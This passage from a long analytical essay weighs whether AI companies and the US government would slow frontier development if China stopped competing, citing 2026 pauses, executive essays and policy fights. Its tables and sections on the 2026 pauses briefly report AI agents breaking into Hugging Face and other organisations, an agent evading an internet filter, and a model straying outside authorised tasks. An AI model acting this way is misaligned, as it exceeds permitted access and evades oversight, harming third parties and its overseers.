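- The gain in capability from better algorithms. Making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The gain in research effort from a more capable model. This is the least certain of the three.

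With the first two values, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point of capability adds at least 15% to research effort. Anthropic engineers reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen 16 points since February 2025, so the reported gain is about 9% a point, compounded. The real figure was probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

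At 9% a point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56, so the feedback would be too weak to sustain itself. Still, if training runs stayed the same size while research staff and compute for experiments kept growing at their usual rate, the model implies that algorithmic progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help. If staff and compute also stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

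These estimates are rough. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and doesn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over a period that began when AI gave researchers little measurable help, so the latest models may add more per point.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume more automation and get a very different result. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, they simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and find that growth becomes explosive within six years. In their model, higher output pays for more research, so the acceleration depends partly on money as well as on better algorithms. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that more agents and compute bring more waste and repetition, which will keep progress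 closer to linear.

In a METR experiment that fits the sceptical view, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found easy improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than returns on human work diminished. That result comes from one run on one task. Faster progress wouldn't settle the question either, since *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback.

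### Who would pay for it

Universities have fallen behind the frontier despite their researchers' enthusiasm. Stanford's 2025 AI Index attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to companies, which could afford the compute. Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train finished models. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

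Automated research adds to the cost. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That comes to $600,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

Suppose funders stopped paying for larger training runs but researchers kept improving their methods. If compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency with which models use it threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, has been growing about 13.5-fold a year. Without growth in compute, it would grow only threefold. Scores on Epoch's index rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress would continue at about 42% of its previous speed. If efficiency has instead been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, progress would continue at about 60% of its previous speed.

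Even these figures may be too high, because many improvements work best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if compute grows to match them, so capability eventually stops improving if compute stops growing. But they add that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow, and that with fixed compute they might look for methods that suit small ones.

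Shifting compute away from research slows progress less than ending the growth of compute. In Gan's illustrative model, a laboratory that halves the share of its compute devoted to research takes 22.1 months to get through the takeoff period instead of 18. But Gan assumes the laboratory's total compute keeps doubling every six months, which requires continued funding for rapid expansion.

### Hughes's technological momentum

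The historian Thomas Hughes had a broader idea of momentum that includes money. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity systems, he argued that a technology is easiest to redirect while it is young. As it grows, it acquires factories, specialists and organisations with an interest in keeping it going. Hughes called this technological momentum, and thought it made a technology harder to change but not unstoppable.

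One of his examples is the German company BASF, which developed a way to make ammonia at high pressure before the First World War. During the war it expanded production enormously because the British blockade had cut off the imported nitrates Germany needed for explosives. When the war ended, BASF's engineers looked for other uses for their skills and equipment. They made methanol and later petrol from coal.

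For AI, this suggests that a rival's disappearance would matter less the later it came. In 2017, when Altman was warning intelligence officials about China, American companies had few people or data centres devoted to large language models. By late 2026 they had long contracts for compute and thousands of specialists, who would have reasons to continue their work even if nobody feared China.

They would still need someone to pay. BASF's petrol couldn't compete with cheap oil. IG Farben, the chemical group BASF had joined, kept producing it with help from the Nazi government, which guaranteed its price and sales in 1933.

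## What AI companies say they would do with a lead, and what they have done

Without a Chinese rival, AI companies would still have revenue, contracts and scientific curiosity as reasons to keep developing AI, but the people who run them could choose to slow down. Several say they would like to. They say competition makes them train and release models faster than they think wise, so a company with a comfortable lead would use some of it for testing and security.

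Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) applies this reasoning to countries. If Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to release products sooner and with less testing. It also expects governments to avoid safety rules for fear of losing ground. It thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

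A lead that size would make it easier for a company to slow down, but the company still might not do so. In 2026, AI companies made many promises about what they would do with a lead, and some of their actions that year can be compared with those promises.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In 2023, he thought that slowing AI made little sense. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a security test. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the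 time well.

His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this may break competition law, so they would need the government's help.
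- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify them.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that if American companies slow down by more than their lead allows, Chinese projects could overtake them and endanger national security. He therefore wants to enlarge the lead, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged democracies to keep it "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips, stopping smugglers and preventing unauthorised distillation. He expects these measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years. According to The Indian Express, he thinks a wider lead would give the United States and China more room to negotiate limits later.

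A 24-month lead would last four years if American companies worked at half speed and Chinese ones at full speed. But if the goal is the largest possible lead, no lead is large enough to justify slowing down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States must lead on, by how much and for how long. Until someone answers these questions, any company can claim that the lead is still too small.

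If China disappeared as a rival, Amodei's limit on slowing down would no longer apply, but his second step would still be necessary because American companies would still compete with one another.

Amodei also wouldn't stop building AI altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November, gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, it will bring great benefits, and companies can make it safe. Only the first depends on a rival. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

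Amodei would use a lead to influence other companies as well as to be more cautious. He thinks Anthropic can raise their safety standards by setting an example, because they copy practices that attract good recruits. This works best if Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes others to race too, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. A company that values a lead for the influence it brings has a reason to keep it, at least while there are competitors to influence.

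### How other companies replied

Most of Amodei's competitors publicly agreed with him within days. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects their replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. The next day he added that companies didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI company, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the essay's direction but thought the details needed work, and he promoted his own proposal for an industry standards body.

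On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If companies can delay models on their own when they see a problem, as he suggests, they don't need a lead or an agreement to be careful. But one delayed release doesn't show that Meta would keep waiting while competitors took its customers.

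None of the four executives said how much he would slow down, or how far behind a competitor would have to be before he did. The part of the plan that Altman accepted at once was letting evaluators into the building, perhaps because that slows a company only a little.

In July 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had already signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central point, quoted in Reece (2026), is that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, reads the letter the same way and reports that the Hugging Face attack then alarmed many more people. The letter shows that some people who build frontier models would welcome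 more time, but it doesn't bind their employers.

### Promises that depend on a rival

AI companies had been making promises about rivals for years before Amodei's essay. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

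The Charter covers what OpenAI would do if it were behind, not how it would use a lead. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing progress. If OpenAI's researchers joined the leader, the leader might advance faster, though it would have one fewer competitor. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the other project was careful enough to help, which it could hardly do without knowing that project's safety standards. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

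In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and promised in it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it replaced this promise with a plan to delay development if it sees a significant risk of catastrophe and also has a "significant lead" over its competitors. Without that lead, it no longer promises to pause. It reasoned that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

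This is the clearest written support for the view that a company would slow down once it was ahead. But Anthropic would need a "significant lead" over every serious competitor. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, the condition is not met, whether Chinese laboratories are seven months behind, two years behind or closed. Anthropic's own leaders also decide whether its lead is significant.

Other companies have reserved the right to relax their rules in response to a competitor. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its own framework that year, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

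| Date | Company and promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI would stop competing and help another project | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI first |
| April 2025 | OpenAI might adjust its safety requirements | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic would delay development | Catastrophic risk is significant and Anthropic has a significant lead |
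| June 2026 | Anthropic would slow down | Every rival does the same |
| November 2026 | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in capability research | None that depends on a rival |

The June entry comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter. Its author had dismissed that promise as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. No promise in the table specifies a lead in months. The two years in the Charter refer to how close another project is to AGI, and Anthropic's 14 days are a fixed wait that applies whether the company is ahead or behind.

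Anthropic's conditions for slowing down also differ. In February it said it would slow down if its rivals were far behind, and in June it said it would do so if they slowed down too. A rival that stopped completely would meet both conditions only if every other serious competitor had also stopped or fallen well behind.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, although neither had a secure lead over the other. OpenAI acted first, moving to contain its agents after it discovered on 20 July that they had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

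| Made public | What the company held back | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its highest risk level for hacking |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
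| 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training evaded an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| 26 October | Anthropic delayed pretraining of a new model by more than a month | It wanted better protection against theft of the model |
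| 30 November | Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused general release of new frontier models | It wanted to get better at detecting misuse |

The August training pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's report linked the September pause to the agent that evaded the filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

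The companies slowed down because their models had done something alarming or because they wanted better security, and they didn't first wait for a larger lead. The last column doesn't mention China, falling sales or a competitor's setback. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", which suggests that it would have gone further, or waited longer, if its competitors had paused too.

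Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, delayed the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest. He says that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay, and that he will extend it if Anthropic's security and safety work isn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. This matters more than a late release because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

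UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which will recover part of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were also moving. If they stay in their new jobs, the transfers could slow capability research for longer than the delay itself.

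Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. So the delay would use up far more of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, if it had one, than of its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and Parrack argues that the country has room to do so. If they are right, the companies could already slow down much more than they have without losing the lead to China, and something else is stopping them.

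The 14-day waiting period is smaller still. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research into making future models more capable, although safety research can begin at once. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier company. Häggström, a mathematician who thinks companies should stop, considers 14 days almost worthless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei says he wants.

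The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. They would lose only the extra help the new model could have given them. That loss is small if each new model is slightly better than the last, and large if a new model can do research that the old one couldn't.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The evaluators who now work with Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down in return has to take Amodei's word for them.

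### What competitors released during the pauses

If companies race mainly because of each other, a pause at one of the leaders should have made the others more relaxed. Their release schedules show no sign of it:

| Period | Company holding work back | What its competitors released |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), SpaceX's Grok 4.6 (12 August), a test version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash (21 August) |
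| Early September | Anthropic | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| Late September | OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) and Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September) |
| October and November | Anthropic | Four Gemini 4 models from Google, the last on 18 November |

Even the companies that were holding work back kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it announced its pause. During the later delay, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

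Google announced Argon five days after news of OpenAI's pause, but this is weak evidence that a rival's stop makes no difference. A company usually decides to build a model many months before it appears, and Argon already existed when the news came out. Google could still have postponed the launch, but it had already made the decisions that determined how fast it advanced. Judging whether a competitor reacted to a pause would require looking at the training runs it started afterwards, which companies rarely disclose.

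Anthropic's pretraining delay is a partial exception. Anthropic was due to begin pretraining in November, and it disclosed the delay about a month after OpenAI announced its September pause. In the one case where a company revealed a choice about future training, it slowed down after its closest competitor did, as one would expect if each company reacts strongly to the other.

But both companies also had a common reason to slow down, because their models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer and both worried about security. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic might have delayed its next model even if OpenAI had continued at full speed. No company stopped in 2026 for a reason that didn't worry the others, such as a bankruptcy or a data centre fire, so there was no clean test of whether one company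 slows down because a rival has.

The pauses were also too short and too narrow to resemble a rival stopping. OpenAI kept serving customers throughout, and its competitors could expect it to resume within weeks or months. Any company that slowed down in September would have fallen behind by the time GPT-6.2 appeared. A competitor that expected OpenAI to stop permanently might behave quite differently.

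The two leading laboratories slowed most visibly, while Google and SpaceX kept releasing models and announced no pause. That fits the theory that only leaders can relax. It also fits the simpler explanation that the most capable models cause the worst incidents, so their developers have the most to fix.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is better evidence of how a company treats a lead. Anthropic used its lead to be cautious, even though no rival had stopped. It finished an early version well before its competitors had anything similar and gave it to selected partners in April 2026, partly so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

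But research on Mythos could continue in the meantime. Anthropic has also been short of compute, so it might have struggled to offer a large new model to everyone. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### How one rival replaces another

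AI companies have named different rivals over time, and several of them exist because their founders wanted to counter an earlier one. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Google had bought DeepMind the year before. That December, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI to counter Google, and it became a second powerful laboratory.

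Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and become a fierce critic of the company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he registered xAI the same month. Both founders could sincerely say that the existing companies couldn't be trusted with AI, but they also gave those companies more competition.

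If one laboratory closed, the others could still hire its people and use its equipment. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow. For a short time it seemed possible that most of OpenAI's staff would move to a much richer company, but Altman returned to OpenAI within days. Computing capacity can also move between competitors, as it does when SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

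First place on Epoch AI's index changed hands at least twice in the 13 months to September 2026, often enough that no leader could relax for long. OpenAI's GPT-5 took the lead in August 2025 with a score of 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it that November with 154, and by September 2026 OpenAI was ahead again with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. Other rankings change even faster. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tied for first place on 7 September, and Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead later that month. By late November Google was claiming first place for Gemini 4 Neon on the same firm's index of coding agents.

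Epoch has never measured a Chinese lag shorter than four months, so every company that lost first place on Epoch's index lost it to another American company. If all Chinese laboratories had stopped in 2023, the same companies would still have overtaken one another, unless fear of China had been making them work faster.

If China stopped, executives who had cited it only as an example in arguing against delay could easily cite the next country with enough chips and talent, though Anthropic currently considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier. Another country would need years to replace China as a military rival, whereas a company that loses one commercial competitor usually has another within a few months.

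According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that they believe in an industry where many companies succeed. They want common standards so that companies don't lose business by putting safety first. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each successive level of capability. This would slow a company whether or not it was in the lead, so nobody would have to decide whether the leader was far enough ahead to slow down.

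### Self-interest before a share offering

Many critics think these promises have more to do with money than safety. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and, in Karpf's view, was winning the AI race. Karpf thinks that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would drop any that got in its way. He is particularly doubtful about evaluators, because he thinks they won't be independent if Anthropic's backers pay them well, and will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn much less than the engineers beside them. Bank supervisors can do their work because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose large fines.

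David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies that feared superintelligence didn't simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination a cartel. A few days before the essay came out, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had argued that AI labs exaggerated security problems because they planned to sell security products.

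Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay in its October listing documents, as a risk that could cost it revenue and let competitors gain ground. After the listing, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsible leadership. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of his second essay, so investors evidently didn't treat the six-week delay as a serious loss. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, though, because a major stock index provider was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy.

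Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest. Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it, and he can care about other things while needing to satisfy investors. The October disclosure also gives his case some support, because a false statement in a listing document can bring legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

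The argument is hard to settle from the proposals, because a company would ask for rules that bound all its competitors whether it wanted to protect its position or sincerely wanted to slow down but feared losing customers to anyone who didn't. Anthropic's sacrifices are better evidence, and the largest on record was holding back Mythos for months. That delay suggests that its leaders will give up part of a lead when they think a particular model is dangerous. Anthropic has not yet given up enough to let a competitor take its place, and its policy since February doesn't require it to.

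## Whether governments would ease off

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules that would slow every company at once, and only governments can impose them. If China fell behind or stopped, the US government would lose one of its main arguments against such rules. It could then stop hurrying companies or require them to slow down. If it only stopped hurrying them, customers, investors and American competitors would still push them to move quickly, so the pace might change little.

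### The China argument in Congress and the states

American politicians regularly cite China when they reject limits on AI. Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, predicted that China would "overlap" the United States if the government regulated AI. Two days later, Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports, he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the country would "lose our edge to China". But he also thought companies should slow down if they wanted to. A voluntary slowdown would shrink the country's lead as much as a compulsory one, so Johnson seems to object to government control at least as much as to a slower pace.

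One of the largest fights was over a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade group leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", as well as advertisements with the same message. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The argument failed at a time when analysts put China only three to six months behind. Some senators wanted to protect children online or their states' right to make laws, so the vote doesn't mean that all 99 dismissed the threat.

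The Trump administration and its allies have kept trying to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast covered the federal attempts in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and a fight in Utah in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | No court ruling |
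| February 2026 | The White House opposed a Republican's AI safety bill in Utah | The bill died, but its author plans to bring it back |
| March 2026 | The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not passed one |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | A sponsor wants stronger state laws to survive |

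States passed 131 AI laws in 2025, about one for every nine bills introduced. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. But Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued.

Opponents of regulation might not be much weaker without the China argument, because they have others. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, focused on the cost of following different rules in different states, especially for small businesses. That objection doesn't depend on China, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports no appeal to China in his remarks.

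Winning these fights might not slow AI development much either. Utah's bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act covers similar duties. A company could meet all of these duties and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

### What voters and defence budgets suggest

Voters already seem willing to accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% wanted AI to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. These answers suggest that voters aren't waiting for China to fall behind before they support a slowdown, though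 it is easy to favour one when a survey doesn't mention what would be lost.

The midterm elections of November 2026 are harder to interpret. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some of them may have been thinking about the effect of data centres on their electricity bills.

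Democrats won both chambers, but not the two-thirds majorities needed to override Trump's veto. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. A weaker China might matter more to the new Congress than to the White House, because it would remove an objection to easing off that some Democrats share.

The United States cut defence spending from about 5.5% of GDP in 1989 to about 3% in 2000, as the Soviet threat faded and then disappeared. Spending rose again after the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the government a different enemy. If the Pentagon no longer feared China, it would probably spend less on AI too, but this would barely slow the leading laboratories because they get so little of their revenue from government contracts.

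### When officials think they are ahead

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the same advice on regulation even as his estimate of the American lead over China grew. In June 2025 he thought China was three to six months behind and warned that excessive regulation could damage American innovation, as Alper reported for Reuters. By June 2026 he had left office and his estimate was six to nine months, but he still opposed strict regulation and insisted that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

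Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles relations with China on AI, has been less consistent about the gap but just as keen to stay ahead. In May 2026 he described China as "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. Less than four weeks later he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth's (2026) *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," as Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports. Trump also believes the United States is ahead and wants to protect that lead, and Kumari quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins."

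Bessent gave a different reason in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. A model can help someone break into a hospital's computers without matching the best American one, so this reason would still apply if China fell much further behind. It would be weaker if China stopped, because defenders would no longer have to prepare for better models, though attackers could keep using the ones they had already downloaded.

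Some evidence suggests that a lead makes officials more relaxed. In Beijing in May, Bessent said the United States could hold talks with China on AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted it would do so if China were equally far ahead. He was discussing how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A government might need a much larger lead before it agreed to slow down.

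### How large a lead would be enough

Qian got no clear answer in Washington and believes no gap in model quality would settle the question. She thinks the fear of China is more psychological than technical. Even if Chinese models stay behind, people can still make other "but China" arguments, about talent, electricity or data.

She thinks these advantages matter little at the frontier. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's advantage in data is doubtful too, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western internet. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

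Kumari cites figures that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year, and that several could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one platform at around a fifth of the cost of American models. An official who wants other countries to buy American AI has reason to be concerned about this. But it is a weak reason to hurry frontier research, because companies could slow that research and still sell the models they have.

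Officials' actions so far can't prove Qian right, because even Sacks's highest estimate of the lead is nine months. An official who would relax with a two-year lead and one who would never relax would both call for speed today.

Late 2024 is a better test, because many experts then thought China was more than a year behind. That November a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", so the apparent American lead didn't reassure its members. In 2023 Joe Biden had ordered developers to report safety tests on their most powerful models to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Americans. China looked far behind both when Biden added safety rules and when Trump removed them, so the presidents' politics probably mattered more than the size of the lead.

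Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", but on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The tightening fits both Qian's view that Washington always wants a larger lead and Amodei's plan, in which the government widens the lead first so that American companies can slow down later. The two will be hard to tell apart until someone in government says how large a lead would be enough.

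### The government's other reasons for speed

If China stopped, the American government would still have economic growth as a reason to want fast AI development. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure for 2026 equal to over 2% of American GDP, though some of that money goes abroad. A law that sharply cut this spending would hurt builders, chip companies and anyone whose pension holds technology shares. In late August, Trump warned that public opposition to data centres threatened the economy as well as America's lead over China.

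Faster adoption of AI could also bring in more tax. The chief economist of Schruers's trade group estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, $561 billion of it from higher tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, but even if it is right, the extra tax would be about $56 billion a year, or roughly 1% of federal revenue. A finance ministry would welcome the money, but the sum is modest compared with a serious risk of catastrophe.

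The armed forces also want AI for use against countries besides China. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, believes that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. Russia would keep improving its drones even if China stopped developing AI. But Russia has no laboratory near the frontier, so the Pentagon could stay ahead of it even if frontier research slowed, mainly by using existing models.

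The government's interest in exports depends more on the rival. Washington wants other countries to build on American chips and models, partly so that they don't build on Chinese ones. If Chinese models stopped improving, American companies could win many of those customers without rushing. The government has also sometimes put sales ahead of keeping its lead. In January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in office, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that every month counts.

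Officials don't always ask for maximum speed. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a House committee the administration wanted the "optimal growth rate" for AI, taking both innovation and security into account. That rate could be lower if China fell behind or stopped, because the government would lose less by waiting. But the government would still see lost growth as a drawback, so it would probably slow AI only if it thought the danger was serious.

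### Knowing that a rival has stopped

Officials would also have to believe that China had stopped. A lack of new Chinese models wouldn't settle the matter, but other signs would help:

| Sign | What outsiders could see | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Customs records, large orders and rentals abroad | How many chips China had smuggled, stockpiled or made itself |
| Power | New substations, cooling equipment and heat from large data centres | Whether the chips were training a model or serving customers |
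| Training runs | Chip and company records, if inspectors had access | Whether training continued on undeclared chips |
| People | Job changes, and reports from whistleblowers | What a small, loyal team was doing |

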